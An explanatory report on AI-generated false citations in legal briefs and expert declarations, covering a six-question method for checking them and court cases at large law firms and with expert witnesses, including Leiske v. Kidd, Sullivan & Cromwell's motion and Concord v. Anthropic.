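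Some errors are obvious to anyone who opens the case. *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), a Fifth Circuit order, describes a brief that cited a decision as reversing a penalty against a lawyer when the court had upheld it. A checker who looks only at the outcome would miss other errors. The lawyer in *Farris* cited *United States v. Anthony* to show that his client had not led a drug operation. He described it as a case where the court threw out a sentence increase for lack of evidence that the defendant had directed anyone. The court did throw out the increase, but because of how the trial judge had counted the participants. The defendant had conceded that he was a director and supervisor.

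The decision must also come from a court whose rulings carry weight with the judge. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) found that eight citations in one company's motion were to decisions that did not support the claim, came from irrelevant jurisdictions or did not contain the quoted words.

There is no sharp line between a false account of a decision and a weak argument, and the Ninth Circuit accepts that some AI errors are hard to distinguish from poor legal reasoning. Lawyers may ask a court to extend an old decision to new facts, but they should make clear in the brief that they are doing so. Writing that a court "held" something it never considered is a misrepresentation, even if the court might well have agreed.

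### Later decisions and missing ones

A decision may pass the first four questions but no longer be the law, because a higher court has reversed it or a later decision has overruled it. In January 2026, for example, the Fifth Circuit set aside a trial court's order requiring a lawyer and his firm to pay about $33,000 of their opponents' fees. A brief that quotes that order accurately could still mislead the judge if it doesn't say that the order was set aside.

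The checker answers the fifth question with a citator, a service that lists later decisions mentioning a case and flags those that criticise or overrule it. The main American ones are Shepard's on Lexis and KeyCite on Westlaw. CourtListener does not show whether a decision is still good law. A flag may concern a different point from the one in the brief, so a lawyer has to read the later decision before dropping the citation. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, has a category for outdated law in his collection of rulings on AI errors. In an Oregon case from December 2025, he recorded that a litigant had cited two overturned decisions and an invented case, and had included a false quotation.

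The sixth question, whether the brief omits a relevant decision, is the hardest because nothing in the brief points to what is missing. American ethics rules require lawyers to disclose to the court any binding, directly adverse decision they know of if the other side has not, but a lawyer who relied on an AI draft may not know of one. Lexis plans to label the false authorities discussed in court rulings as invented citations, mismatched names, invented quotations or invented holdings. Those categories correspond to the first four questions and do not cover missing decisions.

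To find authority missing from a brief, a lawyer should list the legal issues from the facts of the case, preferably before reading the draft, and research each one. The searches should include the words an opponent would use. A lawyer defending a tenant who withheld rent should look for cases that landlords won. Other good sources are the opponent's filings and any later decisions that disagree with those cited in the brief. No search can prove that nothing is missing, so the lawyer should record what they searched.

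### From invented cases to false accounts of real ones

Elrod wrote in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of "false quotes or statements of law attributed to real cases". Her court listed 16 invented quotations and five other misrepresentations in the brief before it, but no invented cases. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin counted ten fabrications of case law, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations for *Mata*, three years earlier. So false accounts of real cases are not new, but invented cases used to get most of the attention.

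Better software explains part of the change. *Who Checks the Citations?* gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight versions of ChatGPT and counted citations that did not exist or belonged to another case. The share of these citations fell from around 25% with early models to 1.23% with a model from mid-2024. Tools connected to a legal database also tend to cite real decisions. The lawyer in *Farris* used Westlaw's AI tool, and all the authorities he cited were genuine.

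Lawyers' own checks probably explain some of it too. Looking up case names catches invented cases but not false quotations, so false quotations make up a larger share of the errors that reach the judge.

Elrod was giving a judge's impression, not a count, and invented cases still appear in briefs. In the ChatGPT experiment, the error rate rose again to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that a Mississippi judge fined lawyers on both sides of one case for citing decisions that did not exist. The first question is still necessary, but it catches a smaller share of the errors than it used to.

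### What the signing lawyer can delegate

An assistant with only a list of citations can check whether the cases exist. To judge whether they support the argument, the assistant also needs the brief, some knowledge of the law and the facts of the client's case. Looking for contrary authority requires even more of this knowledge, and the lawyer running the case usually has the most.

Courts differ slightly on how much of the checking the lawyer who files a brief must do personally. The Sixth Circuit criticised the lawyer in *Farris* for relying on "staff" rather than himself or another attorney, which suggests that another attorney could have done the check. The Ninth Circuit requires whoever files the brief to read the authorities it cites. In *Lnu*, unlicensed law graduates had written the legal arguments, and the lawyers who reviewed them did not normally check the citations.

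More software is no substitute for a person checking the citations. Duane Morris' *AI Hallucinated Case Citations Prompt Sanctions And Delay Class Action Settlement* (2026) describes a lawyer working alone who had about six AI tools check one another. His motion still cited a case that did not exist.

### An invented brief

The following dispute and all of its cases are invented. A bakery stops paying rent because its landlord has left the roof leaking for three months, and the landlord sues. The bakery's lawyer has an AI tool draft a brief arguing that the bakery was entitled to withhold the rent. The draft has twelve citations, of which seven are sound. The other five are wrong:

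- *Harlow v. Pell* does not exist.
- In the draft's quotation from *Dunmore v. Vance*, a tenant "may withhold the rent" until the landlord makes repairs. The decision says "may withhold part of the rent".
- In the draft's quotation from *Osgood v. Tarrant*, the tenant must give "prompt notice" of the defect. The decision says "prompt written notice", and the bakery only telephoned.
- The draft cites *Ellery v. Marsh* for the rule that a tenant who withholds rent may stay in the building. The tenant in that case argued this, and the court disagreed.
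- The draft cites *Kessler v. Boyd* for a shop landlord's duty to repair the roof. That case was about a flat, and the court applied a statute that covers only homes.

The draft also leaves out *Whitcombe v. Rudd*, in which the state's highest court held that a business tenant who promises to pay rent "without deduction" can't withhold it. The bakery's lease contains that promise.

| Question | Errors it finds | Errors still in the draft |
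|---|---|---|
| Does the decision exist? | *Harlow* is invented | 5 |
| Do the name, court, date and page match? | None | 5 |
| Are the quoted words in it? | *Dunmore* has lost "part of" and *Osgood* has lost "written" | 3 |
| Does it support the sentence? | *Ellery* rejected the argument and *Kessler* covers only homes | 1 |
| Is it still good law? | None | 1 |
| What contrary authority is missing? | *Whitcombe* | 0 |

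A checker who only looked up the cases would find eleven of the twelve and might think the brief nearly perfect. After five questions, the lawyer would have found everything wrong with the citations, but the bakery would still probably lose because of *Whitcombe*. The citator does not lead to *Whitcombe*, because the judges in that case did not mention any of the twelve. The lawyer finds it by reading the lease, noticing the words "without deduction" and searching for them. An assistant who had only the brief would have no reason to run that search.

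### Checking after the last edit

A check covers only the wording the checker saw. If a colleague later changes "may" to "must" in "a court may reduce the rent", the cited decision might no longer support the sentence. Moving sentences can also leave a quotation attached to the wrong case, as the Ninth Circuit noted.

Corrections made by an AI also need to be checked. AFP describes a Louisiana case in which a law clerk found invented quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked the AI to fix them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that were not in the cited decisions or misrepresented them.

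One solution is to freeze the citations, the quotations and the sentences they support once they have been checked, so that anyone who wants to change one has to send it back to the checker. If a freeze is impractical, the checker can use software to compare the checked version with the version about to be filed, and recheck every changed passage. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) passes on the sensible advice to review everything at the end of drafting and editing. It is safer to read the important decisions early, though, because a lawyer who leaves the whole check until the end may discover on the day of the deadline that the main authority is invented. The final review can then cover quotations, late changes and a last look at the citator.

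### Repairing a false claim

The quickest fixes often leave the false claim in place. If the bakery's lawyer deletes the quotation marks around the words from *Dunmore*, the brief no longer misquotes the case, but it still wrongly states that a tenant may withhold all the rent. Deleting only the citation to *Harlow* leaves a legal claim without authority. According to Vaquill, a legal data company, an Oregon court held in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* that removing fake cases while keeping the statements of law was not a correction.

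Replacing an invented citation does not solve the problem if nobody reads the new case. The lawyers in *Lnu* asked to replace their two invented cases with real ones that had similar names. They had cited one of the invented cases to show that reports on conditions in a country can support an asylum claim, but the replacement's only mention of such reports was that those in an earlier case had little value as evidence. In *Lipe v. Albuquerque Public Schools*, a party's list of corrections replaced invented cases with real ones but added a quotation that was not in the case cited. *Verify, Guide, Train* (Robinson, Dickens and Gershenfeld, 2026) describes a revised brief that still contained half a dozen AI errors after the court had raised concerns about the first version.

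A proper repair starts with the legal claim. The lawyer works out what the law is, finds a decision that supports it and checks the new citation against all the questions again. If there is no such decision, the lawyer must change the claim or remove it. The bakery's lawyer could write that a tenant may withhold part of the rent, but would then have to explain why the bakery withheld all of it.

If a lawyer finds an error after filing the brief, the Ninth Circuit expects the lawyer to tell the court and the other side immediately, describe the error and explain how it happened. Calling an invented case a "typographical error" makes matters worse.

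Fixing an omission may take more rewriting than fixing a false citation. Mentioning *Whitcombe* in a footnote would tell the judge about the case but not answer it. The bakery's lawyer would need either to argue that a promise to pay "without deduction" does not apply when the landlord has broken its own promise to repair the roof, or to advise the bakery to settle.

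## Fabricated citations that passed review at large law firms

In *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When challenged, they submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000 in June 2023, according to Charlotin's summary.

The two lawyers said their research subscription gave them poor access to federal cases. Large firms usually have written rules on AI, staff who check citations and full access to case-law databases. Yet some of these firms have since filed invented citations and quotations.

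### How many cases, and at which firms

Charlotin's list of court rulings on AI errors had only about 90 entries in spring 2025, according to *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype* (Mukunda, 2026). It had 1,455 on 17 May 2026. By 10 October the total was 2,184, of which 1,492 came from the United States, according to Vaquill. That is about five new entries a day since May, although some may be older rulings that took time to reach him.

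Part of the growth probably comes from lawyers using AI more. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports an estimate by Stanford researchers that, in Santa Clara County, California, the share of lawyers' complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit) showing signs of AI assistance rose from about 5% in 2024 to about a third in 2026. On one sample of complaints, changing a single detector setting raised the share flagged as AI-written from roughly 10% to roughly 98%, so the researchers calibrated their estimates against known cases of AI errors.

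Many of the entries on Charlotin's list don't involve lawyers. When Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford downloaded the American cases in October 2025, 160 involved people representing themselves. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, she analysed the other 114, leaving out expert witnesses. Some cases involved more than one firm, so she classified 129 firms and government offices by size. Half were lawyers practising alone, and another 39.5% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Only eleven firms had more than 25 lawyers, and two of those, K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan, had more than 1,000.

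Large firms may well make fewer of these errors, since they have more people to check a brief and, as Pfefferkorn points out, overworked lawyers in small offices have the most reason to rely on AI. But her figures can't show how much safer large firms are, because small practices dominate the American legal profession and would account for many of the cases even if every lawyer were equally careful. Comparing error rates would require a count of the AI-assisted briefs each kind of firm files, and nobody has made one.

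Her data also end on 7 October 2025. Courts have since dealt with errors by lawyers at several more large or prominent firms. Judges asked those firms to explain themselves, so their cases show more clearly than the totals how a false citation gets past review.

### Leiske v. Kidd: a check delegated by the firm's AI lead

In January 2026, Richards, Layton & Finger represented the plaintiffs in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over the advance payment of legal fees. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* calls the firm one of Delaware's most prominent. Richard Rollo, who signed the plaintiffs' brief, chaired the firm's AI subcommittee. According to Brinsa, he was testing Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool the firm had not approved for general use, and used it to help draft and condense the arguments. He assigned the cite check to a junior attorney and a paralegal. When they finished, he filed the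 brief without reading the authorities or rechecking the citations himself.

That was on 22 January. Five days later, the defendants' lawyers pointed out in their reply that the brief contained invented citations and quotations, and false statements of law. The next day, Rollo admitted that he had not verified the AI's work, attributed the oversight to the paralegal's review and filed a corrected brief, according to *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), a letter that the judge, Vice Chancellor Lori Will, wrote that July.

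The correction removed the quotation marks from the false statements of law but kept the statements. For example, the new version still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the idea that fiduciaries, such as company directors, nearly always share the financial interests of the company they serve. *Perconti* is about someone using corporate funds for personal benefit and doesn't contain that idea. A lawyer who had checked the decision could hardly have kept the sentence.

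When the defendants listed the remaining errors, Rollo complained that they should have talked to him before going to the court. He also insisted that the cited authorities were real and supported his arguments. Will answered that there is "nothing to negotiate or compromise" when a lawyer submits false citations.

Will ordered Rollo to explain how the check had worked, including what instructions the paralegal had received, which databases the checkers had used and whether any attorney had verified the cited text. She also asked whether the paralegal's edits had made it into the filed version. That was a sensible question because a correction can get lost even after a checker finds the error.

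Rollo later accepted full responsibility, according to Brinsa. But in August, Law360's *Richards Layton Under Fire Amid Bid To Avoid AI Sanctions* reported that another firm had asked to give Will more facts about what it called inconsistencies in Richards Layton's account.

### Sullivan & Cromwell: two layers of review

Sullivan & Cromwell, a prominent Wall Street firm, filed an emergency motion on 9 April 2026 in the US bankruptcy proceedings of Prince Global Holdings. Lawyers at an opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found errors in the motion. Andrew Dietderich, who leads Sullivan & Cromwell's restructuring practice, learned of them a week after the filing and wrote to the judge two days later. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucinations in Filing by a Top Law Firm* (2026) reproduces the substance of his letter.

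The firm's safeguards were strong on paper. Each lawyer had to complete two training modules before using generative AI, and the firm tracked completion. The training taught lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything", and the office manual required them to check every answer and citation from an AI program. The firm also had a procedure for reviewing citations in all documents, whether or not AI had helped write them.

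Dietderich told the judge that the lawyers preparing the motion had not followed the AI policy. The general citation review should have caught the errors anyway, but it missed them and other mistakes that seem to have been wholly or partly human, so it was weak even as an ordinary cite check.

Lat's *An AI Screw-Up By... Sullivan & Cromwell?* reports that the corrections filled three single-spaced pages. *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI-generated errors* (Wilbur, 2026) counts dozens of them across several documents. Many fixed wrong page numbers or false accounts of what a court had decided, and others replaced or removed authorities that AI seems to have invented. The Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* reports that the motion also misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code. Bankruptcy lawyers use that text every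 day, and checking a quotation against it takes a minute or two.

Dietderich took responsibility but did not identify the AI tool, the person who used it or the people who reviewed the citations. Lat guesses that an associate did the drafting. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether the second reviewers looked up the cases and missed the errors, checked only the format of the citations, or ran out of time.

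After the errors were discovered, the firm rechecked its other filings in the case. It found clerical errors and one confused citation, but nothing it attributed to AI. That makes a failure by everyone working on the case less likely, though the firm was checking its own work.

### Research that changes hands

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 insurance case in California, a lawyer at Ellis George used several AI tools to outline a brief. The lawyer sent the outline to lawyers at K&L Gates, who used it in the brief without knowing that AI had produced the research. Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed as special master to handle disputes over evidence, found that apparently nobody at either firm had checked the research. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist.

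Wilner found the errors himself. He wrote that the brief's authorities had persuaded him, or at least intrigued him, and that he looked up the decisions to learn more. When he questioned two citations, the lawyers sent him a new version that removed those two but still contained other AI errors. They had not traced the errors back to the outline.

A firm's ban on AI does not keep invented citations out of drafts it receives from outside. Wilbur describes *Reddy v. Saroya*, in which a Calgary lawyer had banned AI tools at his firm but used an argument that an outside contractor had drafted. The Alberta Court of Appeal held him responsible for the invented citations in it.

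At Gordon Rees, a firm of more than 1,600 lawyers, the problem was one lawyer, Cassie Preston, who knew where the text had come from. She represented a creditor in an Alabama hospital's bankruptcy. ABA Journal's *BigLaw firm won't be sanctioned for hallucinated cases after paying attorney fees* reports that opposing lawyers found citations in her motion that did not exist, did not contain the quoted words or did not support her point.

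She then filed a second brief with more false citations. It reused one of the invented quotations, now attributed to a different case.

In August 2025 Preston told the court that nobody had used generative AI to prepare the motion. She later admitted that this was misleading and that she had known someone else, not an associate at the firm, was using it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *One of the 100 Biggest American Law Firms Pays >$50K* (2025) quotes her explanation that she had taken the case as a favour to a close friend, had little experience in that area of law and did not have time to learn it. A lawyer in that position is less likely to notice a misdescribed case, so she needed the cite check more than most lawyers would.

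### A check that stopped at the case name

In *Pennantia v. Rose Cay Maritime*, the maritime lien dispute mentioned earlier, two invented quotations survived more than eleven rounds of revision because the lead lawyer had checked only the cases, not the quotations. His firm had only ten lawyers and was answering an urgent request for an injunction. He asked an AI program for an outline on 28 July 2025 and left for a planned holiday on 2 August. All the revisions took place between 28 July and 4 August.

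According to the filing that The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces, the brief also cited other authorities that supported the same point. That may have made the false quotations harder to notice, since anyone checking the argument would have found support for it. Each round of revision improved the argument or the prose, but none required anyone to open the cited decisions.

### Where the reviews broke down

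Most of what is known about these reviews comes from lawyers who were hoping to avoid punishment, and some lawyers' explanations, including Preston's first account, have proved false. In another matter that Brinsa describes, a federal prosecutor told a court that he had filed a draft by mistake, but the invented quotations had come from an AI platform. Justice Department investigators found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candour. Details that count against the lawyer who gives them, such as Rollo's admission that he never checked the authorities, are easier to trust.

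The lawyers in *Leiske* and *Lacey* relied on checks that other people had not done or not done properly. Rollo could see that a cite check had taken place, but not what his colleagues had compared. The K&L Gates lawyers received research from fellow lawyers and saw no reason to suspect that AI had produced it. In both cases, the work looked more reliable after a professional had handled it, although nobody had checked it properly.

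Extra reviewers help much less when they depend on each other. Suppose two reviewers can each find 80% of the citation errors in a brief. If they work independently, 4% of those errors get past both. If the second assumes that the first checked the citations and reads only for argument and style, 20% get through. Real reviewers fall somewhere in between, because even people who work separately tend to miss the same plausible errors.

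Several lawyers, including the one in *Pennantia*, also treated their account of a case as accurate because the case existed. Rollo defended his corrected brief by saying that the authorities were real. Preston called her errors "at most, citation or paraphrasing errors", a description the judge rejected. A false statement about a real case is no less serious than an invented case for the judge who has to rely on it, but a lawyer can more easily dismiss it as a slip.

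AI can also introduce these errors late, when the lawyers think the research is finished. Rollo used the tool partly to condense text. At Buchalter, another large firm, an associate who had used AI for "wordsmithing" took the blame for invented cases in a 2025 filing, according to ABA Journal's *Buchalter escapes sanctions after associate who used AI for 'wordsmithing' takes blame*. A lawyer who asks a tool to polish a paragraph probably won't think of the result as new research, so the citations may not be checked again.

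Rules and training did not prevent any of this. Gordon Rees had an AI policy from June 2023 and updated it in July 2025. Richards Layton's policy, also from July 2025, required an experienced lawyer to review AI output for accuracy, and Brinsa reports that more than 200 employees had completed its AI ethics training before the firm filed the *Leiske* brief. Rollo must have known about the risk, because he had attended several courses on it and led some of the firm's training.

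These cases show that a firm can't infer from its policy that a particular brief has been checked. Sullivan & Cromwell tracked whether each lawyer had finished the training, but Dietderich's letter mentions no similar tracking of whether anyone had verified the citations in a given motion. The cases don't show that such policies are useless, because the invented citations that lawyers catch before filing don't become public.

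Gordon Rees has since tried to fill that gap with a rule on cite checking. Every attorney must check whether each case is still good law and whether the citations "reflect what the cases actually say", or confirm that another lawyer on the matter has done so. The second option is practical because it saves six lawyers from reading the same decisions, but what went wrong in *Leiske* could happen again if the confirmation is only a colleague saying "yes, that's done". The maritime firm's new rule is somewhat stricter, because attorneys must certify before filing that they have verified every citation and quotation against an official source.

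Lawyers were short of time in several of these cases, but none of the courts treated a deadline as an excuse. Sullivan & Cromwell was preparing an emergency motion, the maritime lawyers were opposing an injunction, and Preston had taken on a case she had no time for. Urgency encourages lawyers to use AI and leaves them less time to check its output, which they usually do last.

### Why courts spared some firms and not others

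Courts have punished the lawyer and spared the firm in some cases, and done the reverse in at least one.

| Case | Lawyers | Firm | Court's main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) | Shared a $5,000 fine | Shared the same fine | The lawyers acted in bad faith, and nothing excused the firm |
| *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025) | No penalty | Two firms had to pay about $31,100 | The lawyers had been candid, but both firms had failed to check |
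| *Pennantia v. Rose Cay* (2025) | No action | No action | The lawyers took responsibility and changed their procedures |
| Buchalter (2025) | No formal sanction | No formal sanction | The firm's remedial steps satisfied the judge |
| Gordon Rees (2025) | Public reprimand and removal from the case | No sanction, after it had paid $55,721 in opponents' fees | The lawyer persisted after a warning, while the firm took reasonable steps |
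| *Leiske v. Kidd* (2026) | $2,500 fine | No sanction | The lawyer failed to verify the brief, but the firm had a policy and training |

The legal test explains some of the differences. Under federal Rule 11, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal claims have a basis in existing law, and the firm shares responsibility for a violation unless there are "exceptional circumstances". Delaware's Court of Chancery has the same rule. The judge in *Mata v. Avianca* found no exceptional circumstances, so the firm shared the fine. In November 2026, Will decided that Richards Layton's policy and training counted as exceptional circumstances.

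Judge Christopher Hawkins, who heard the Gordon Rees case, instead considered the court's inherent authority and looked for bad faith. He found bad faith by Preston, who had kept filing false citations after her opponents pointed them out, but not by the firm, which had paid the opponents' fees without haggling, investigated her other filings and retrained its lawyers. He still ordered the firm to send his opinion and its new policies to all its attorneys and to collect an acknowledgement from each.

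One reasonable argument for treating firms this way is that a firm with 1,600 lawyers can't read every citation in every filing, and it would have less reason to invest in a policy and training if they earned it no credit. But a firm that knows its training records will protect it has less reason to pay someone to check citations against the decisions, which is what catches errors. As Brinsa puts it, the training "protected the firm" but not the brief. It also seems odd to call a policy and a training course "exceptional circumstances" when many large firms now have both.

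The penalties also seem too small to change much by themselves. Dietderich charges clients $2,500 an hour, according to Lat, so a fine like Rollo's is about what one hour of a senior partner's time costs. The publicity and, for Preston, having to give the opinion to every client, opponent and judge in her pending cases probably hurt more.

How lawyers responded after the errors were found mattered a great deal. The *Mata* lawyers stood by their invented cases, and Preston repeated hers. The maritime lawyers explained exactly what they had and had not checked, and the judge took no further action. In *Tovar v. American Automatic Fire Suppression*, however, defence counsel from a firm of more than 250 lawyers avoided sanctions because the other side had not followed the procedural rules for requesting them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Concludes Filings (from >250-Lawyer Firm) Contained AI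 Hallucinations* (2025) still quotes the judge as "deeply troubled" by their conduct.

Courts are less consistent about lawyers who sign a brief that somebody else researched. In *Lexos v. Overstock*, a patent case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas ordered every Lexos lawyer on the signature block to explain the unchecked citations. Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* reports that the court fined lawyers including David Cooper, who came from a second firm and had to pay $1,000, but did not sanction another signer.

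Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that in November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Delaware fined two lawyers for errors in a brief but did not fine the local lawyer, who had received it at the last minute. The local lawyer took responsibility for the errors, and the judge found that he had broken the rules of professional conduct. A lawyer who receives a finished brief an hour before the deadline can't count on the same leniency. It is safer to ask for more time or decline to sign.

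### Errors that nobody reported

All of these cases are known because someone outside the firm looked up a citation. Opposing lawyers found the errors in *Leiske* and in the Sullivan & Cromwell and Gordon Rees filings, and the special master found those in *Lacey*. Boies Schiller, one of the opposing firms, may have been more alert than most because its own lawyers had filed documents containing AI errors the year before.

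Opposing counsel does not always read a filing in time to catch its errors. Sullivan & Cromwell's emergency motion, for example, asked in part for ex parte relief, an order that a judge can grant before hearing from the other side. In *Leiske*, the defendants found the errors in the January brief and then identified similar citation problems in the plaintiffs' earlier summary judgment papers, which apparently no one had checked until then.

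Even an error that an opponent notices may not appear on Charlotin's list if the lawyers quietly correct the brief or settle before the judge rules. He generally includes a case only if a court has found or implied that a party relied on invented material. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucination Stemming from Contract Lawyer's Research* (2025) adds that most American rulings come from state trial courts and never reach Westlaw, which makes them hard to find, and calls the known cases "likely just the tip of the iceberg".

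False accounts of real cases are probably the most under-reported errors, because looking up the case name does not expose them. To estimate how often such errors get past review, researchers would have to randomly sample filed briefs from firms of different sizes, including briefs no one has complained about, and read the cited decisions.

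## Fabricated citations in expert evidence

Lawyers also file expert declarations, which somebody else signs. In these written statements, a specialist such as a doctor or a statistician gives a court an opinion and the reasons for it, usually under penalty of perjury. Dyer, Karim and Park (2025) explain in *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions To Exclusion* that federal Rule 702 requires the opinion to come from reliable principles and methods. A judge who finds it unreliable can exclude it, and a party that loses its expert may lose the case.

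Lawyers may not check an expert's references because they assume the expert knows the literature. The expert, who often held the opinion before starting to write, may also leave the references unchecked, treating them as clerical work to finish at the end. A law firm's usual cite check doesn't help much because the references are mostly articles and reports, and case-law databases don't contain sources such as toxicology journals.

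### Kohls v. Ellison: invented articles

In 2023, Minnesota banned the use of deepfakes (realistic AI-generated video or audio) to influence elections. When a comedian and a state legislator challenged the law on free-speech grounds, Attorney General Keith Ellison filed a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology. Hancock used AI to draft the declaration and charged $600 an hour, according to Minnesota Reformer's *Misinformation expert used AI to draft testimony containing misinformation about AI* (2024). Two of the articles he cited did not exist. A third was real, but Government Technology reports that the AI listed four incorrect authors for it.

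Hancock explained, according to the law firm Dechert (2024), that he had written bullet points, put "[cite]" where he meant to add a reference later, and asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to turn them into paragraphs. The model replaced the placeholders with invented references. Hancock pasted the paragraphs into his declaration and edited them, extensively by his own account, without noticing the invented references.

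This is plausible, and the judge thought so too, but it rests on Hancock's memory. He said he could not remember exactly what he had typed. His opponents pointed out that ChatGPT keeps a log.

The state's lawyers said they had relied on Hancock to write the substance of the declaration and identify the supporting literature. Their explanation, as quoted in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Plaintiffs’ Response Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Keith Ellison’s Motion* (2024), a brief for the other side, mentions no check of the references by the lawyers themselves. Such a check would have required no knowledge of deepfakes. Law360's *Stanford AI Expert Reamed For Erroneous AI-Generated Brief* reports that Hancock's link to one of the invented articles did not work. The opposing lawyers raised the error on 15 November 2024, two weeks after the state filed the declaration, and a law professor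 uninvolved in the case confirmed it within four days.

Judge Laura Provinzino excluded the declaration in January 2025. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs’ Motion to Exclude*, she accepted that the mistake was innocent and did not fault Hancock for using AI in his research. He normally checked references with software when writing academic articles, and it troubled her that he had not done so for a document signed under penalty of perjury. She wrote that citing fake sources "shatters his credibility with this Court", even if his claims were accurate. She declined to consider a corrected version. The ruling covered only the request for a preliminary injunction, an early order to block the law while the case continued.

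Hancock's correction may also have been wrong. He had cited an invented article for the claim that people are more likely to believe deepfake videos than false text, and he replaced it with an editorial he had co-written. According to his opponents, the editorial reports that people detect deception about equally well in text, audio and video, and only speculates that deepfakes could have more impact. Provinzino did not rule on this objection. If the opponents were right, Hancock replaced a fabrication with a misrepresentation, as some lawyers did when they corrected their briefs.

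### Concord v. Anthropic: a real article under the wrong name

The error in *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic* began with a real article. Music publishers were suing Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, over song lyrics. The two sides disagreed about how many of Claude's exchanges with users Anthropic should hand over as a sample. Olivia Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, signed a declaration proposing a 25% margin of error.

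One of Anthropic's lawyers at Latham & Watkins gave a sworn account of what happened next, Dukanovic (2025), in *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365*. A colleague had found an article through Google that seemed to support Chen. Dukanovic gave Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted legal citation. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s attorney from Latham* (2025) sets the citation in the declaration beside the correct one:

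| Part of the reference | In the declaration | In the real article |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Julien Dutant and Julia Staffel | Owen McGrath and Kevin Burke |
| Title | *A Statistician's Guide to Making Sound Inferences from Noisy Data* | *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events* (main title) |
| Journal and year | *American Statistician*, 2024 | The same |
| Volume and first page | 78, page 437 | The same |
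| Link | Opens the real article | The same |

To check the reference, Latham's team clicked the link, read the article and judged that it supported Chen's statement. They even corrected the volume and page numbers, but they did not notice that the title and authors were wrong. Anyone could have seen this by comparing the footnote with the article's first page, which is easier than judging whether the article supports the statement. The team also missed two smaller errors introduced by the same formatting, a changed title in one reference and an extra word in a company's name in another.

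### Why a working link hides the error

Looking up an invented article or case usually shows that it doesn't exist. In *Concord*, however, the link opened a real statistics article on the right subject, so the reference seemed genuine. The team could then concentrate on the article's content and had no obvious reason to look back at the footnote.

The publishers' side discovered the problem by checking the listed authors instead of the link. According to PYMNTS, their lawyer told the court that one of the supposed authors had said the paper did not exist. A search for the title would have raised the same doubt.

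But searching for the title doesn't always work. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order to Show Cause* (2026), from a lawsuit over dietary supplements, describes an expert's reference to an article on telling similar drug molecules apart. The reference had the wrong author, journal and year (2022 instead of 2019), and the last few words of the title were wrong. A search for that title would probably still have found the real article, and a checker who stopped there would have missed the errors. To catch both kinds of altered reference, the checker has to compare every part of the reference with the article.

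### What the *Concord* court did

Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the citation "a plain and simple AI hallucination". But in her *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025), she treated it as less serious than Hancock's because the article existed and a person had found it. She struck out only the paragraph of Chen's declaration that relied on it, but said the error weakened the credibility of the whole declaration.

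She was more concerned about the manual check and wrote that it was unclear how a person could have missed a completely different title. A standing order in the case also required the lead trial lawyer to certify having personally verified the content, but nobody had done so.

The publishers also raised an objection that would have applied even if the citation had been accurate. In Concord Music Group's *Publishers’ Response to Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025), they pointed out that the real article recommends a margin anywhere from 10% to 50%, while Anthropic had described 25% as widely accepted for very rare events. Dukanovic was right that 25% is consistent with that range, but this does not make it the accepted figure.

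The difference had a large effect on the size of the sample. The standard formula for estimating how common something is gives

n = 1.96² × (1 − p) / (p × m²),

where n is the number of records needed, 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, p is the share of records expected to be relevant (0.00006 in this case) and m is the margin of error as a fraction of p. A 25% margin needs about 1 million records, and the 5% margin that the publishers wanted needs about 26 million. The range in the article, from 50% to 10%, runs from about 256,000 records to 6.4 million. Van Keulen settled on about 11.3%, or 5 million records. The article therefore supported Anthropic's figure only as one choice among many.

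### Later cases

Courts have since disagreed about whether a party should lose its expert over false references. In litigation over contaminated valsartan, a blood-pressure drug, a toxicologist's report contained about ten false references. A court-appointed special master let the toxicologist's opinion stand in September 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Expert Report Admitted Despite AI Hallucinations in Citations* (2025) quotes the special master's reasoning that the expert's method was otherwise reliable, so the better remedies might be making his side pay costs and letting the other side question him about the references at trial. The district judge never reviewed that decision, because she ended the case in the defendants' favour on other grounds.

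The plaintiffs said the false references were mostly background. The defendants replied that the expert had copied wording from the fake sources and had testified, before conceding the point, that he had read them. One of the articles he said he had reviewed was dated 2027, two years after his testimony. Lawyers therefore have good reason to ask an expert for a copy of each article, because an expert who is asked only whether he has read it may confidently and mistakenly say yes.

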